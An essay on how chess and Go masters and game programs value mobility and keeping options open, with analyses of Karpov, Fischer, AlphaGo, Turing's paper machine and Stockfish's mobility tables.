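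A player who chose moves only to increase mobility could go wrong. For example, after each side has moved its king's pawn two squares, White can raise the queen's number of moves from 4 to 14 by moving it to g4. Black then develops a knight to f6, attacking the queen, and White has to use another turn to move it. The players in Slater's sample were trying to win, and they gained mobility mostly through moves that had other merits. The same lead in mobility may be worth less to a player who pursues it for its own sake.

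Slater took Turing to mean that strategic advantage produces mobility and not the reverse. He replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before other signs of an advantage. If so, the extra moves cannot simply be the result of material already won. But Slater gave no figures for this, and the order of events would not prove that mobility produces the advantage, because good placement of the pieces could produce more moves immediately and a winning attack later.

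The strength of the players is another possible common cause. A stronger player may have more moves available after the opening and then win because the opponent blunders in the endgame, even if the extra moves had no effect. Slater's games were between masters, who differ less in strength but still differ, and neither he nor Barthelemy adjusted for this. A new study could check whether the side with more moves still won more often in games between players with similar ratings that Stockfish scored as equal at move 20. Even then, the extra moves might only be a sign of some other advantage that Stockfish's score did not reflect.

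Other speakers doubted that mobility alone was enough to guide play. In MacDonald and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good argued, much as Shannon had, that a program should apply a measure such as mobility only to quiet positions. Slater agreed. F. L. Stumpers cited masters of the 1920s who had succeeded with less mobility. In Alekhine's Defence, for example, a knight moves around the board without increasing Black's mobility. Slater attributed the change partly to fashion.

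The dispute continued in 1987 with *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental*. The article proposes other definitions of mobility as more useful, without denying the correlation with winning. It also argues that an extensive "second-order" analysis, which goes beyond a simple count, would not be worth the computing time.

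## What chess and Go masters teach about restricting the opponent and delaying commitment

Chess and Go masters teach their students to take away the particular moves an opponent needs and to delay irreversible decisions. Both kinds of advice are about options, but masters rarely tell students to count moves, and they treat some options as far more important than others.

Strategy books and annotated games are expert testimony. Their writers have played and studied thousands of games, but they choose their own examples, usually games in which the advice worked. *Boa Constrictor* (Kapnisis, 2025) analyses four games by the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, all of which he won. It doesn't compare them with games in which players did the same things and lost.

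Agreement among chess teachers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them learned from the same books. One of the most influential is Aron Nimzowitsch's *My System* (1925). In *Nimzowitsch's My System*, Winter collects widely differing opinions of the book, including the view that Nimzowitsch lives on in every chess master. Strategic advice is also hard to check. In his foreword to *The Chess Puzzle Book 4* (Müller and Markgraf, 2012), a book of exercises, the Russian trainer Mark Dvoretsky admits that such exercises often have no unique solution, and that even a computer often doesn't rate one move clearly above the others.

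### Prophylaxis

In chess, prophylaxis means working out what the opponent wants to do and preventing it. Nimzowitsch, who introduced the term, distinguished two forms. Outer prophylaxis stops the opponent's plans, especially moves that would free a cramped position. Inner prophylaxis gives extra protection to important points in one's own position, such as the pawn at the base of a chain.

Dvoretsky made this a habit by telling players to ask after every move what the opponent would play if it were the opponent's turn, as Müller and Markgraf explain. His students use this imaginary pass to find the plan they should stop, while programmers use it in null-move pruning to reduce the search.

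Tigran Petrosian, world champion in the 1960s, was known for restricting his opponents. According to a saying quoted in *The Most Important Concept In Chess*, he prevented his opponents' ideas before they had thought of them. Müller and Markgraf give his 1962 game against Schweber as an example. The game was a King's Indian Defence, in which Black usually counterattacks by pushing a pawn to f5. Petrosian locked the position on that side of the board by advancing his own pawns there, though the advance looked like an attack. He then broke through on the other side. Schweber didn't push the pawn to f5 until move 37, when he was already two pawns down, and he resigned six moves later.

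Petrosian had made the pawn push bad, not illegal. A count of legal moves would therefore have missed most of what he achieved.

### Karpov against Unzicker

Karpov's win against Wolfgang Unzicker at the 1974 Chess Olympiad shows how a player can deny the opponent an option while keeping it for himself. By move 24 material was equal, and the a-file was the only open file. Karpov, playing White, had a rook on a2 facing Unzicker's rook on a8. With his other rook on c8, Unzicker could exchange one pair of rooks and then bring the second rook to the a-file.

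Karpov moved his bishop from e3 to a7, directly in front of the black rook. If Black took the bishop, White would recapture and win a rook for a bishop. Karpov then brought his other rook to a1, so that both his rooks stood on the file behind the bishop. He could now open the file at any time by moving the bishop away, while Black could not open it without losing material.

Nearly all of White's gain in mobility relative to Black came from restricting Black. The bishop had seven legal moves on e3 and only five on a7, where it also blocked White's own rook. But leaving e3 opened lines for the queen and the other rook, so White's total rose by one. Black's rook on a8 went from seven legal moves to two, one of which was the losing capture.

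Neither of Black's rooks moved again. Karpov gained more space on the other side of the board and brought his queen to g6, while Black moved his king back and forth between f8 and g8. After White's 44th move the material was still equal, but White had 37 legal moves to Black's 20. The difference of 17 would be worth 1.7 pawns in Shannon's formula.

Records of the finish differ. In Kapnisis's version, Karpov finally moved the bishop off a7 on move 46 and Unzicker resigned. ChessBase's *Modern Classics* and the score published by the grandmaster Leitão both end at move 44, with the bishop still on a7.

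It is less clear how much Karpov gained by waiting so long. Kapnisis shows that he could have exchanged bishops and opened the file on move 37 or move 39, winning in either case. The delay was harmless because Black could do nothing useful with the extra time. Kapnisis believes that Karpov's slowness also made it hard for opponents to stay composed and alert, which would matter less against a computer. On move 37 Karpov chose a rook move that Kapnisis thinks kept open the option of putting his queen on a1, though he never used that option.

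Karpov was also the stronger player. He was rated 2700 and Unzicker 2535, and a player with that lead is expected to score about 72%, whatever the players' styles.

Another of Kapnisis's examples shows how a move can reduce mobility at first and increase it later. Against Boris Spassky, also in 1974, Karpov retreated a knight from c3 to b1. The knight had six legal moves on c3, though two of them led to squares guarded by a black pawn. It had only two on b1, but five moves later it reached f3, where it had seven.

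### Solid moves in Go

Go teaching developed separately from chess teaching, so similar advice in both is more convincing than agreement between two chess books. Go's nearest equivalent to prophylaxis is *honte*, a Japanese term that Fairbairn's *Honte* (2013) translates as "the safe and sound move". It repairs a weakness before the opponent can exploit it, and often looks too slow at first.

Fairbairn's *Major contribution by Takao Shinji to AI debate* describes an example from Takao, a leading Japanese professional. One of White's groups has a weak point. If White plays elsewhere, Black can threaten to cut the group apart and soon afterwards take a second important point. This leaves the group clumsy and without eyes, the enclosed spaces it needs to survive. White can prevent this with one quiet move.

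Takao points out that players can easily see the damage if White leaves out the repair, but have much more trouble seeing what else White gains by making it. Part of the gain is the freedom to fight nearby later without having to return and rescue the group.

Even professionals disagree about when such moves are worth a turn. When Takagawa Kaku played a honte early in a game against Go Seigen, some critics called it slack. Takagawa rejected the criticism at first but later came closer to accepting it. A reader of Fairbairn's 2013 essay cited an opposing maxim, that a position with no weaknesses is a sign of inefficient play. Since strong Go programs arrived, professionals have come to regard the plain repair in Takao's example as slack, and look for a repair that also puts immediate pressure on the opponent.

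### Keeping the tension

Two opposing pawns are in tension when each can capture the other. Chess teachers often advise players to leave such an exchange available instead of making it. Speelman (2022), in *The importance of irresolution*, observes that between equal players, the one who releases the tension first often suffers.

Karpov and Unzicker reached a typical case after White's 12th move. White had pawns on c3, d4 and e4, and Black had pawns on c5, d6 and e5. White's d-pawn was in tension with Black's c-pawn and e-pawn. The table shows what these three pawns could do before and after each main change to the structure.

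| Situation | White's d-pawn | Black's c-pawn and e-pawn | Effect on the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension kept | Can take on c5 or e5, or advance to d5 | Either can take on d4, or the c-pawn can advance | Both players must prepare for several structures |
| White takes on e5 and Black retakes | Gone | Only the c-pawn can advance | The d-file opens, and a white knight may head for d5 |
| White advances to d5 | Blocked | Only the c-pawn can advance | The centre is closed, so play moves to the sides |
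| Black's c-pawn takes on d4 and White retakes | A new d-pawn can take on e5 or advance to d5 | The e-pawn can take on d4 | The c-file opens, and some tension remains |

The best squares for the pieces depend on which structure appears. For example, a white knight may be strong on d5 after an exchange on e5, but it cannot go there if a white pawn occupies the square. Exeter Chess Club's *To take is a mistake* stresses that this uncertainty is hard for both players, and perhaps a little harder for Black, who has less room to rearrange pieces. Black may accept a cramped position, hoping White will choose the wrong plan.

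But Karpov ended the tension on his next move by advancing the pawn to d5. Kapnisis praises that decision and criticises Unzicker's previous knight move for inviting it. Unzicker was probably wrong to keep the tension. Players now prefer the line in which Black first exchanges pawns on d4.

### Aji and probing moves

In Go, *aji* means the latent possibilities in a position. For example, a few surrounded stones may look lost but can still help with a later cut or invasion nearby. Go Magic's *Aji* distinguishes this from the general potential of empty space, because aji depends on a hidden weakness or other unresolved situation among stones already on the board.

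Players try not to destroy their own aji, a mistake known as *aji keshi*. Go Magic's *Aji Keshi* gives the example of an unnecessary threat to cut. The opponent answers by connecting, which repairs the weakness, and the attacker has nothing left to exploit later. The threat would have been more useful if saved until the cut could achieve something.

A probe is a move that makes the opponent choose between several reasonable replies before it is clear which is best. Hiddema, a strong Dutch amateur, works through a corner position in *Probe examples* (2011). Black places a stone inside White's corner, and White has to answer or lose a stone and the corner with it. White has two main replies:

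- White can connect solidly. This leaves no gap to cut, but Black can later link the probing stone to friendly stones along the edge, which is worth a good number of points.
- White can play down to the edge, which isolates the probing stone but leaves a gap where Black may later cut.

Connecting turns out better if Black gets to play first on the neighbouring side of the board, because the gap then becomes dangerous. If White plays there first, the gap no longer matters and isolating the stone turns out better. Hiddema notes that professionals connect more than twice as often as they isolate, but regularly do both.

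Black must therefore probe before anyone has played on that side. Suppose that the right reply is worth four points more than the wrong one, and that each player is equally likely to play there first. If White could wait, White would always gain the four points. Having to choose now, White gains them only half the time, and so loses two points on average. The loss may be larger, because Black knows White's choice and can aim for the surroundings that make it wrong. In a forum discussion, Butler's *Probes*, one contributor sees this as a key idea of probing, and another, Bill Spight, adds that a probe risks little because the player can usually abandon the stone.

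Experts have not always recognised good probes. Fairbairn writes in the same discussion that nobody tried one now-standard probe until 1857. The master Honinbo Shuho had to champion it for years before it became routine.

### Three reasons to wait

Masters may advise waiting for different reasons. One is that the player will know more later. White would like to delay the choice in Hiddema's corner because later moves will show which reply is better. This is option value, the benefit of being able to choose after learning more. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so the player learns what the opponent decides and what the player had not managed to calculate.

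Another reason is that an unused threat ties down the opponent. If Unzicker had moved his rooks off the a-file and the back row, Karpov could have moved his bishop and invaded along the file. A contributor to Sensei's Library's *Forum for Aji* writes that leftover possibilities in Go can also force the opponent to play more slowly or timidly elsewhere.

A player may also delay an exchange because it would help the opponent, not to learn more before deciding. In a simple position from Exeter Chess Club, each side has two rooks, and a white rook on d1 faces a black rook on d8. If White captures, Black recaptures with the other rook and controls the file. White cannot then challenge that control by moving the other rook to d1, because Black would capture it with checkmate. The same would happen in reverse if Black captured first.

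Exchanges can also help a player who is short of space. The club quotes the English grandmaster Michael Stean on the opening that Karpov and Unzicker played. Stean thinks Black has room for three of his knights and bishops but may not have room for the fourth, so White should avoid exchanging any of them. This helps explain why Karpov was keen to prevent the exchange of rooks.

These reasons for waiting apply in different situations. A player who could foresee the rest of the game would gain nothing by waiting for information, but would still keep a useful threat in reserve and avoid a harmful exchange. Without an opponent, information would be the only reason to wait. Karpov's bishop move is therefore little evidence about the value of options in general, because it worked by restricting an opponent and denying him a helpful exchange. His later rook move, which kept a square available for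 the queen, is a better example of option value, but there is no sign that it affected the result.

### When waiting loses time

Unzicker also lost by waiting. Kapnisis thinks Unzicker should have advanced his c-pawn to c4 on move 20. He could then have rearranged his pieces and exchanged rooks on the a-file, with decent chances of equalising. Instead, he made a quiet move with another pawn and advanced the c-pawn two moves later, by which point Kapnisis considers the advance a mistake. Karpov blocked the a-file on his second move after that.

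Nimzowitsch taught players to release the tension in some positions. In a passage from *My System* reproduced on Lichess, he tells players who risk being unable to bring out their pieces to take "a radical cure" by exchanging in the centre. Waiting would leave those pieces stuck and give the player fewer useful options later. Speelman advises defenders to keep some tension for as long as possible, but accepts that they sometimes have to settle for an obviously worse endgame.

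Preventive moves also take time. *How To Ignore A Threat And Win* warns that they can disrupt the coordination of a player's own pieces and give up the initiative, and recommends ignoring some threats. The Free Press Journal's *Chess* suggests that players who have found a threat and a way to stop it also ask whether they need to stop it at all. Slow moves are most harmful for a player with a temporary advantage, who may have to use it before it fades.

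Go players face the same problem. They sometimes have to destroy their own aji to defend, and playing a probe too early may make them miss a bigger move elsewhere. If they play it too late, the opponent already knows the right answer. In Hiddema's corner, once White has extended along the neighbouring side, White can isolate and capture the probing stone, and Black loses points.

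## When to give up flexibility: turning temporary advantages into lasting ones

Chess players call an advantage static if it lasts on its own, and dynamic if it fades unless the player uses it. An extra pawn is a static advantage, and so is an opponent's weak pawn, such as one with no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files to defend it. A lead in bringing out pieces is dynamic. So is an attack on a king that has not yet castled, because the opponent may need only a move or two to bring the king to safety.

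Much of the advantage that a mobility count measures is temporary. In the Smith-Morra Gambit, White gives up a pawn for a lead of 24 legal moves, and one quiet pawn move by Black cuts the lead to 14. White's pieces already have good squares and gain little from another quiet move, while Black's are still at home and gain a lot. If both sides only improve their positions, Black catches up and is still a pawn ahead. White has to use the lead while it exists, for example by making two threats at once, so that Black must return the pawn or accept a lasting weakness. Chess players call this converting the advantage.

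The boundary between temporary and permanent advantages is not sharp. Exeter Chess Club's *When and where to attack (Steinitz' accumulation theory)* lists control of a file as a permanent advantage, although exchanging rooks can end it.

### A duty to attack

Textbooks usually credit the rule about using a temporary advantage to Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official world chess champion. Exeter Chess Club's *The Theory of Steinitz* reproduces the historian David Hooper's 1984 summary, which says that the game begins in balance and stays balanced if both sides play correctly. An attack from an equal position should therefore fail and leave the attacker's pieces badly placed, so players should wait for an advantage before attacking. Once the advantage is big enough, they "must attack or the advantage will be dissipated".

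Hooper could not find that last point in Steinitz's own works. It comes from Emanuel Lasker, who took the title from Steinitz in 1894 and later explained Steinitz's ideas to a wide public. Winter (1988), in *Steinitz, Lasker, Potter and ‘Modern Chess’*, follows the dispute over who deserves the credit. The Australian player Cecil Purdy argued in 1978 that the ideas were really Lasker's. Steinitz had insisted in 1890 that the principles in his book were his own. In a short summary of the theory published in 1901, Lasker told players not to attack without an advantage, but did not mention a duty to attack with one.

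Steinitz's *The Modern Chess Instructor* (1889) describes conversion from the side of the defender, who outlasts the opponent's dynamic advantage. In some openings, he writes, a player can let the king come under attack early, win material while the attack lasts, and then exchange the heavy pieces to reach a better ending.

The chess trainer Iossif Dorfman tried to turn such advice into a procedure in *The Method in Chess* (2001). A player first identifies a critical position, which Dorfman defines as one that calls for a decision about an exchange or a change in the pawn formation, or that comes at the end of a series of forced moves. The player then draws up a "static balance". *Learning from the Best II* does this by comparing king safety, then material, then who would stand better without queens, and then the pawns. A player whose balance is negative must look for dynamic play at once.

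In *Game of the Week XXII*, Bajarani and Durarbayli recommend Dorfman's shortcut of asking whether each side could improve its position independently of the other. The side that is ready to improve is statically better. Waiting helps that side, so its opponent has to act, even at some risk. Keeping options open is therefore good advice for the statically better side but bad advice for its opponent.

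Watson, in *One Good, One Bad [Part One]*, a review of Dorfman's book, objects that the method leaves so much to judgement that a player can use it to justify almost any decision afterwards. A player might judge the balance to be negative, attack, and later find that quiet defence was better. The book contains 93 of Dorfman's own games, and Watson could not find a negative comment on Dorfman's play in any of them, so the games illustrate the method without testing it.

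### Fischer gives up his best piece

The seventh game of the 1971 match between Bobby Fischer and Tigran Petrosian has long been a model of how to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Petrosian had lost only two of his 42 games before the match, according to *Historical riddle* (Müller, 2020). After 21 moves, material was level. Fischer, playing White, had a knight on c5 that no black pawn could drive away. Petrosian had a bishop on d7 that textbooks would call bad, because most of his pawns stood on squares of its colour. Fischer took the bishop with the knight, and Petrosian recaptured with a rook.

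Counting legal moves gives little reason for the exchange. The admired knight had seven moves and the bad bishop nine, but Black's rooks gained five moves once the bishop was gone. The table counts each side's moves as if it were that side's turn. It also includes the alternative that most chess programs prefer, advancing the a-pawn two squares to a4.

| Position | White's moves | Black's moves | White's lead |
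|---|---|---|---|
| Before White's 22nd move | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| After 22 Nxd7+ Rxd7 | 38 | 23 | 15 |
| After 22 a4 | 45 | 27 | 18 |

In Shannon's formula, the exchange lowers White's score by 0.3 pawns. White also loses the choice of where to use the knight and when to exchange it.

In return, Fischer got a position that was easier to play. Petrosian could no longer move his bishop to b5 and trade it for White's, so Fischer now had the only light-squared bishop. Moving the knight also cleared the c-file for a rook. Fischer's rook reached c7 two moves later, and by move 31 both his rooks were on the seventh row, where they attacked pawns and confined the king. Petrosian resigned after move 34, although he was a pawn ahead by then.

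*Solution of the endgame riddle* (Müller, 2020) reports that analysis by Zoran Petronijevic, Charles Sullivan and readers of the ChessBase website found that the exchange was a mistake, although annotators had praised it for decades. White would have been winning after 22 a4, which keeps more pieces on the board and restricts Black's bishop. The pawn move doesn't change either count in the table, because the bishop can still legally go to b5, even though the pawn could then capture it. After the exchange, Petrosian could have drawn by advancing his d-pawn on the next move.

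He moved a rook instead, which should have lost. Fischer missed the win on move 27, Petrosian made another losing move, Fischer missed the win again on move 28, and Petrosian replied with the decisive error. By this analysis, each player made three mistakes that changed the result.

Müller still sees practical merit in the exchange because it made White's plan very clear and Black's position very hard to defend with the clock running. Fischer may have improved his chances against a human opponent while giving up a win against perfect play, though one game is not enough to show this. Players who can calculate further have less need to simplify. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, a 2025 paper, is consistent with this explanation, but programs might keep the tension for other reasons.

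### Trading down when ahead

Players who are ahead in material usually try to exchange pieces. Suppose White has a queen, two rooks and a bishop, worth 22 points, against a queen and two rooks, worth 19. If the players exchange queens and both pairs of rooks, White has a bishop and Black has no pieces except the king. White leads by three points in both positions, so the exchanges don't change the material score in Shannon's formula. But the bishop now faces no opposition, and Black has lost the pieces that could have produced a surprise attack.

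Exchanges reduce both players' options, which suits the player who is winning, because surprises can only help the opponent. *Learning from the Best II* gives an example in which Black is two pawns up but has four white pieces aimed at its exposed king. Black should try to exchange queens, because it would win without them on the board, whereas if they stay White may give checkmate before the extra pawns matter.

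Which pieces a player exchanges also matters. A king and bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, so White in the first example needs to keep at least one pawn that can become a queen. Steinitz advised players with strong pawns to exchange queens and bishops but keep the rooks, because rooks support advancing pawns well and are poor at stopping them. The defender should do the opposite. Steinitz also worried that students who often started games with extra material would get into the habit of exchanging pieces just to reduce the forces.

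### Turning influence into points

In Go, a strong wall of stones facing an open area scores no points by itself. Players call this strength thickness, and they usually benefit from it by attacking. If the opponent has a weak group nearby, the player drives it towards the wall. The group may well escape, but while the opponent uses moves to save it, the attacker's stones surround territory on the other side.

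As with a lead in development in chess, a player also has to gain something from influence before the opponent can neutralise it. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, placed six stones along the second line from the edge, which Go players traditionally consider a terrible place for them. The stones secured only four points and gave White both strength and influence. But they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo then gradually wore down White's influence from above and below until it had a winning advantage. Baker and Fan add that a wall may become a target if its owner does not reinforce it.

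### Why AlphaGo gave up points

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (VentureBeat, 2017) quotes DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, who explained that the program maximises its probability of winning rather than its margin, so it takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk".

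Maximising the chance of winning can conflict with maximising the average margin. Suppose a safe move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while a bold move wins by 20 points 60% of the time and otherwise loses by 20. The average margin is 0.45 points for the safe move and 4 points for the bold one. A program that maximised its average margin would choose the bold move and lose eight times as often. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), this kind of conflict is why training AlphaGo's successors on the score would have made them weaker.

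A contributor to the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* points out that human professionals also reduce uncertainty when they are ahead. Another contributor warns that after smaller plays, a later mistake may lose more points than the remaining lead. Giving up points is therefore safe only for a player who can play the rest of the game accurately.

Losing some of these points did not make the win safer. When several moves all lead to a nearly certain win, a program that rates moves only by the chance of winning rates them about equally, even if one scores more points. Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board, helps separate this indifference from caution because it has no points to give up for safety. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) found that a version of AlphaZero trained on Hex, with no reward for winning quickly, sometimes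 took more moves to win than it needed.

*SAI* (2019) measured the habit in Go by comparing Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo's methods, with SAI, a program that can aim for high scores. Both played a much weaker opponent. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's wins and 11 of Leela Zero's. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games, while SAI won 194. This suggests that SAI lost a few games by aiming for points, though the programs also used different networks.

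To win by more points, SAI estimates its chances as if the opponent had extra points. A program that is ten points ahead may rate almost every move as winning, but if it calculates as though the opponent had nine more points, careless moves lower its estimated chance of winning. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a different solution in KataGo, another strong Go program, which maximises a mixture of the probability of winning and a reward based on the score.

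### When options lose their value

Flexibility is useful because it helps a player win, so its value falls as the lead becomes safe or the game nears its end. A player who is certain to win gains nothing from another good option, and the fewer moves remain, the less time a player has to use one. Some game-playing programs therefore use formulas that give less weight to freedom of action and more to payoff as the end approaches.

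When to give up flexibility depends partly on the opponent. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) discusses a chess position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, forced an immediate draw. A human expert called the move the worst practical choice among many that draw, because Black could have kept the game going at no risk and given White chances to go wrong. AlphaZero treated all drawing moves as equally good. Keeping the game going would have helped only against an opponent who might make a mistake.

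However, the decline is not steady. Steinitz advised players to leave as many pawns as possible on their starting squares until the endgame, because a pawn there can advance either one square or two. That choice can let a player escape zugzwang and leave the opponent in it. The option has little value while many pieces still have harmless moves, but it may decide the game once those pieces are gone.

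## What weight chess and checkers programs give to mobility

A programmer who adds mobility to an evaluation function has to decide how much weight to give it relative to material. If the weight is too low, the program will keep an extra pawn even as its pieces run out of useful squares, and if it is too high, the program will give up pawns for moves that don't help it. Shannon guessed that ten moves were worth a pawn. Later programmers could test different weights over many games, so the weights they kept are a rough measure of mobility's value in material, at least when combined with that program's search and other evaluation terms.

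### Turing's square roots

Alan Turing told the 1950 symposium that players should not try to maximise mobility, but his own chess program came close to doing so. He and his friend David Champernowne designed it in 1948, before any computer could run it, so Turing worked out its moves with pencil and paper. The program scored each queen, rook, bishop and knight by the square root of the number of moves it could make, counting a capture as two moves. A piece with one move scored 1, a piece with four scored 2, and a piece with nine scored 3. An extra move therefore added most to the score of a piece that had few moves.

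In a game that Turing recorded, the program played White and on its seventh move pushed a pawn from h2 to h4. This increased the moves available to the rook behind the pawn from one to three, which raised the rook's score from 1.0 to 1.7. The rules also gave 0.2 for each row a pawn advanced, so the total gain was 1.1, as Turing recorded. On its next move the program pushed the pawn on the other edge from a2 to a4. The rook there went from two moves to four, and the gain was 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The squares the rooks gained were behind their own pawns, where the rooks served no purpose, and Turing's note describes both pawn moves as "most inappropriate moves from a positional point of view".

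The formula also rewards a player for spreading moves among the pieces. Friedel and Kasparov (2017), in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, analyse White's fourth move in the same game, knight from g1 to f3. The queen's moves fell from six to three, the knight's rose from three to five, and a rook got its first move. The three pieces had nine moves in total before and after, but the sum of their square roots rose from 4.1 to 4.9. One of the knight's moves was a capture, so by Turing's full rule the gain was 1.0.

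Turing treated open lines near the king as a danger. He imagined a queen on the king's square and subtracted the square root of the number of moves it would have from the position's score. Because of this rule, the modern reconstruction that Friedel and Kasparov describe begins the game by moving the king's pawn one square instead of the usual two. The longer move adds 0.2 more for the pawn but subtracts 0.4 more for the king.

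Turing's program compared material first and used the positional score only to choose between moves that came out equal, so no amount of mobility could make it give up a pawn. The score also left out the mobility of Black's pieces. It therefore rewarded a player's own freedom to move but, unlike Shannon's formula, gave no credit for restricting the opponent.

### Why a plain move count goes wrong

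The pointless checks that Slater warned about can also lose material. At Shannon's weight, a check that cuts the opponent from 30 moves to 3 is worth 2.7 pawns, so a program whose search stops there will sacrifice two pawns to give it. The opponent then moves the king and has about 30 moves again. By then the program may have found another check at the end of its search, and it will give up material for that one too.

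An amateur engine from early 2020 evaluated positions only by the difference in legal moves. Its author hoped that sensible play would follow, because captured pieces and checkmated players have no moves, but he called the experiment a failure. A rook that could not yet move added nothing to the score, and rooks often stay shut in until well after the opening, beyond the reach of the engine's search. The engine also gave up knights too easily, since a knight never has more than eight moves. When the author gave the queen's moves extra weight, the engine protected its queen better but sacrificed smaller pieces to give the queen more squares.

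Fixed piece values prevent these mistakes because they reflect moves a piece may have later. Averaged over all 64 squares of an empty board, a knight has 5.25 moves, a bishop 8.75, a rook 14 and a queen 22.75. The traditional values of 3, 3, 5 and 9 put the pieces in much the same order. Material is therefore a crude estimate of long-term mobility, and a separate mobility term only has to correct it for the current position.

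### Stockfish's mobility tables

Stockfish, a free chess program, has been among the strongest in the world for more than a decade. Its source code from 2022 contains a hand-written evaluation with a separate mobility table for each type of piece. The program counts the squares a piece attacks, excluding some, and looks up a bonus or penalty for that count in the table. Each entry has one value for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and the program blends the two as pieces leave the board.

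| Piece | No squares | 4 squares | 8 squares | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | −62 / −79 | 3 / 7 | 37 / 26 | 37 / 26 (8 squares) |
| Bishop | −47 / −59 | 39 / 21 | 62 / 65 | 96 / 98 (13 squares) |
| Rook | −60 / −82 | 4 / 72 | 41 / 133 | 67 / 175 (14 squares) |
| Queen | −29 / −49 | 18 / 39 | 41 / 76 | 119 / 221 (27 squares) |

The first number in each pair is for the middlegame and the second for the endgame, in the program's internal units. For comparison, the same code gives 49 in the middlegame for a rook on an open file. In the endgame it gives 269 for a pawn one step from promotion that no enemy pawn can stop.

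Stockfish's mobility tables start below zero, so a piece with few squares loses some of its material value. The values rise more and more slowly as the number of squares grows. For rooks, the curve is close to Turing's formula, in which a piece gains one point for each step from zero moves to one, from one to four, and from four to nine. In Stockfish, those steps are worth 36, 28 and 37 for a rook in the middlegame, and 67, 87 and 67 in the endgame.

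Unlike a count of legal moves, these counts do not change when a player is in check, so the program gains no mobility advantage from pointless checks. The program leaves out squares that enemy pawns attack, as well as squares occupied by the player's own king or queen, by pieces shielding the king from attack, or by pawns that are blocked or have hardly advanced. Squares occupied by the player's other pieces do count, so a bishop gets credit for guarding a knight. A rook's count can also include squares beyond another friendly rook, because the two work together on the same line.

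The 2015 version of Stockfish that *Giraffe* describes had a stricter rule that excluded squares controlled by any less valuable enemy piece. A queen, for example, got no credit for squares that an enemy knight, bishop or rook covered. By 2022, Stockfish excluded only squares controlled by enemy pawns. The forum contributor who found that a finer definition of safety did not help his program used the same simple rule.

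The program separately penalizes rooks trapped by their own king. Suppose White has moved the king to g1 without castling, with a rook on h1 and a pawn on h2. The rook has no squares that count, so it scores −60 for mobility in the middlegame. The penalty for being trapped is another 55, doubled to 110 because White can no longer castle. The total is −170, whereas a rook with five squares scores +14.

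A program can give mobility more or less weight in the endgame, depending on the piece. In Stockfish, as a rook's mobility goes from no squares to the maximum, its score rises by 127 in the middlegame and 257 in the endgame. For a knight, the increases are 99 and 105. Stockfish also values pawns more highly in the endgame, so the endgame increase for rooks is smaller when measured in pawns, and the knight's mobility loses value.

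The program applies the same tables to both players and subtracts one total from the other. Because the curves flatten, it is usually best to restrict an enemy piece that already has few squares. Reducing a knight from two squares to one lowers the opponent's score by 41 points in the middlegame, but reducing it from eight to seven lowers it by only 9. Both reductions would be equal in a plain count of moves. The code also gives a small bonus of 6 or 7 points for each weakly defended square that both sides attack, which its developers describe as a bonus for restricting the enemy's pieces.

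### Playing without the term

A more direct way to measure mobility's value is to remove it from a program and see how much worse the program plays. In a newsgroup post titled *Mobility in evaluation functions*, King (1997), who wrote the chess program Francesca, remembered reading that Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the development of the checkers program Chinook, had put the value of a mobility term at "about a ply". A program with the term would then score quite well against a copy that lacked it but searched one ply deeper. King was not sure where he had read this, and nobody who replied gave a source, so it is weak evidence.

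If the estimate is right, it also limits how much time a program can usefully spend counting moves. In the 2020 engine, listing the legal moves in every final position took almost as long as searching another ply, so a term worth one ply would bring no benefit. The calculation is much faster in programs that already track which squares each piece attacks. Robert Hyatt told King that calculating mobility took almost no extra time in his program Crafty.

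Hyatt used mobility only for bishops. He had tried it for every piece and did not like the results. He thought mobility came from playing well and that maximising it would not make a program play well, much as Turing had argued. He preferred terms that rewarded what he saw as better mobility, such as a bonus for a rook on an open file.

Valavan Manohararajah had made a similar decision with his program Rajah. When it counted moves for rooks and queens, it made strange moves just to increase the count, even though these pieces are often well placed without many moves. He kept the term for bishops because it might help with those stuck behind their own pawns. Stockfish's later tables partly support both programmers' decisions. In the middlegame, increasing a bishop's mobility from two squares to four adds 25 points, while the same increase for a rook adds only 4. In the endgame, it adds 55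 points for a rook, which a program without a rook mobility term would leave out.

King found that without mobility, Francesca often got "slowly squeezed to death". With it, the program still lost games but played more interestingly. The two versions did practically the same on the BT2450 set of test positions. Such tests usually ask for one best move, which a search can often find with any evaluation function, so they may miss a squeeze that develops over many moves. But King did not report enough games to show that the mobility term made Francesca stronger.

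Stockfish's evaluation includes a formula for danger to the king that takes the difference in mobility into account. In the program's code, the developers estimated that this use of mobility was worth about half a point of Elo, the unit of chess ratings. That would raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They estimated that the number and type of pieces attacking the king were worth about 10 points. The half-point estimate does not cover the main mobility tables, which the program uses separately from the danger formula.

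### Letting the program find the weights

Some programs have also adjusted their own weights, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program did in work he published in 1959 and 1967. The terms available to it included the number of squares a side could move to, and a version of that count that left out squares where the piece could simply be captured. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2004) describes how the learning worked. Samuel fixed the value of being a checker ahead, and the program changed the other weights so that its score for each position agreed better with its scores for the positions that followed. If Samuel had let every weight vary, the program could have achieved perfect agreement by setting them all to zero.

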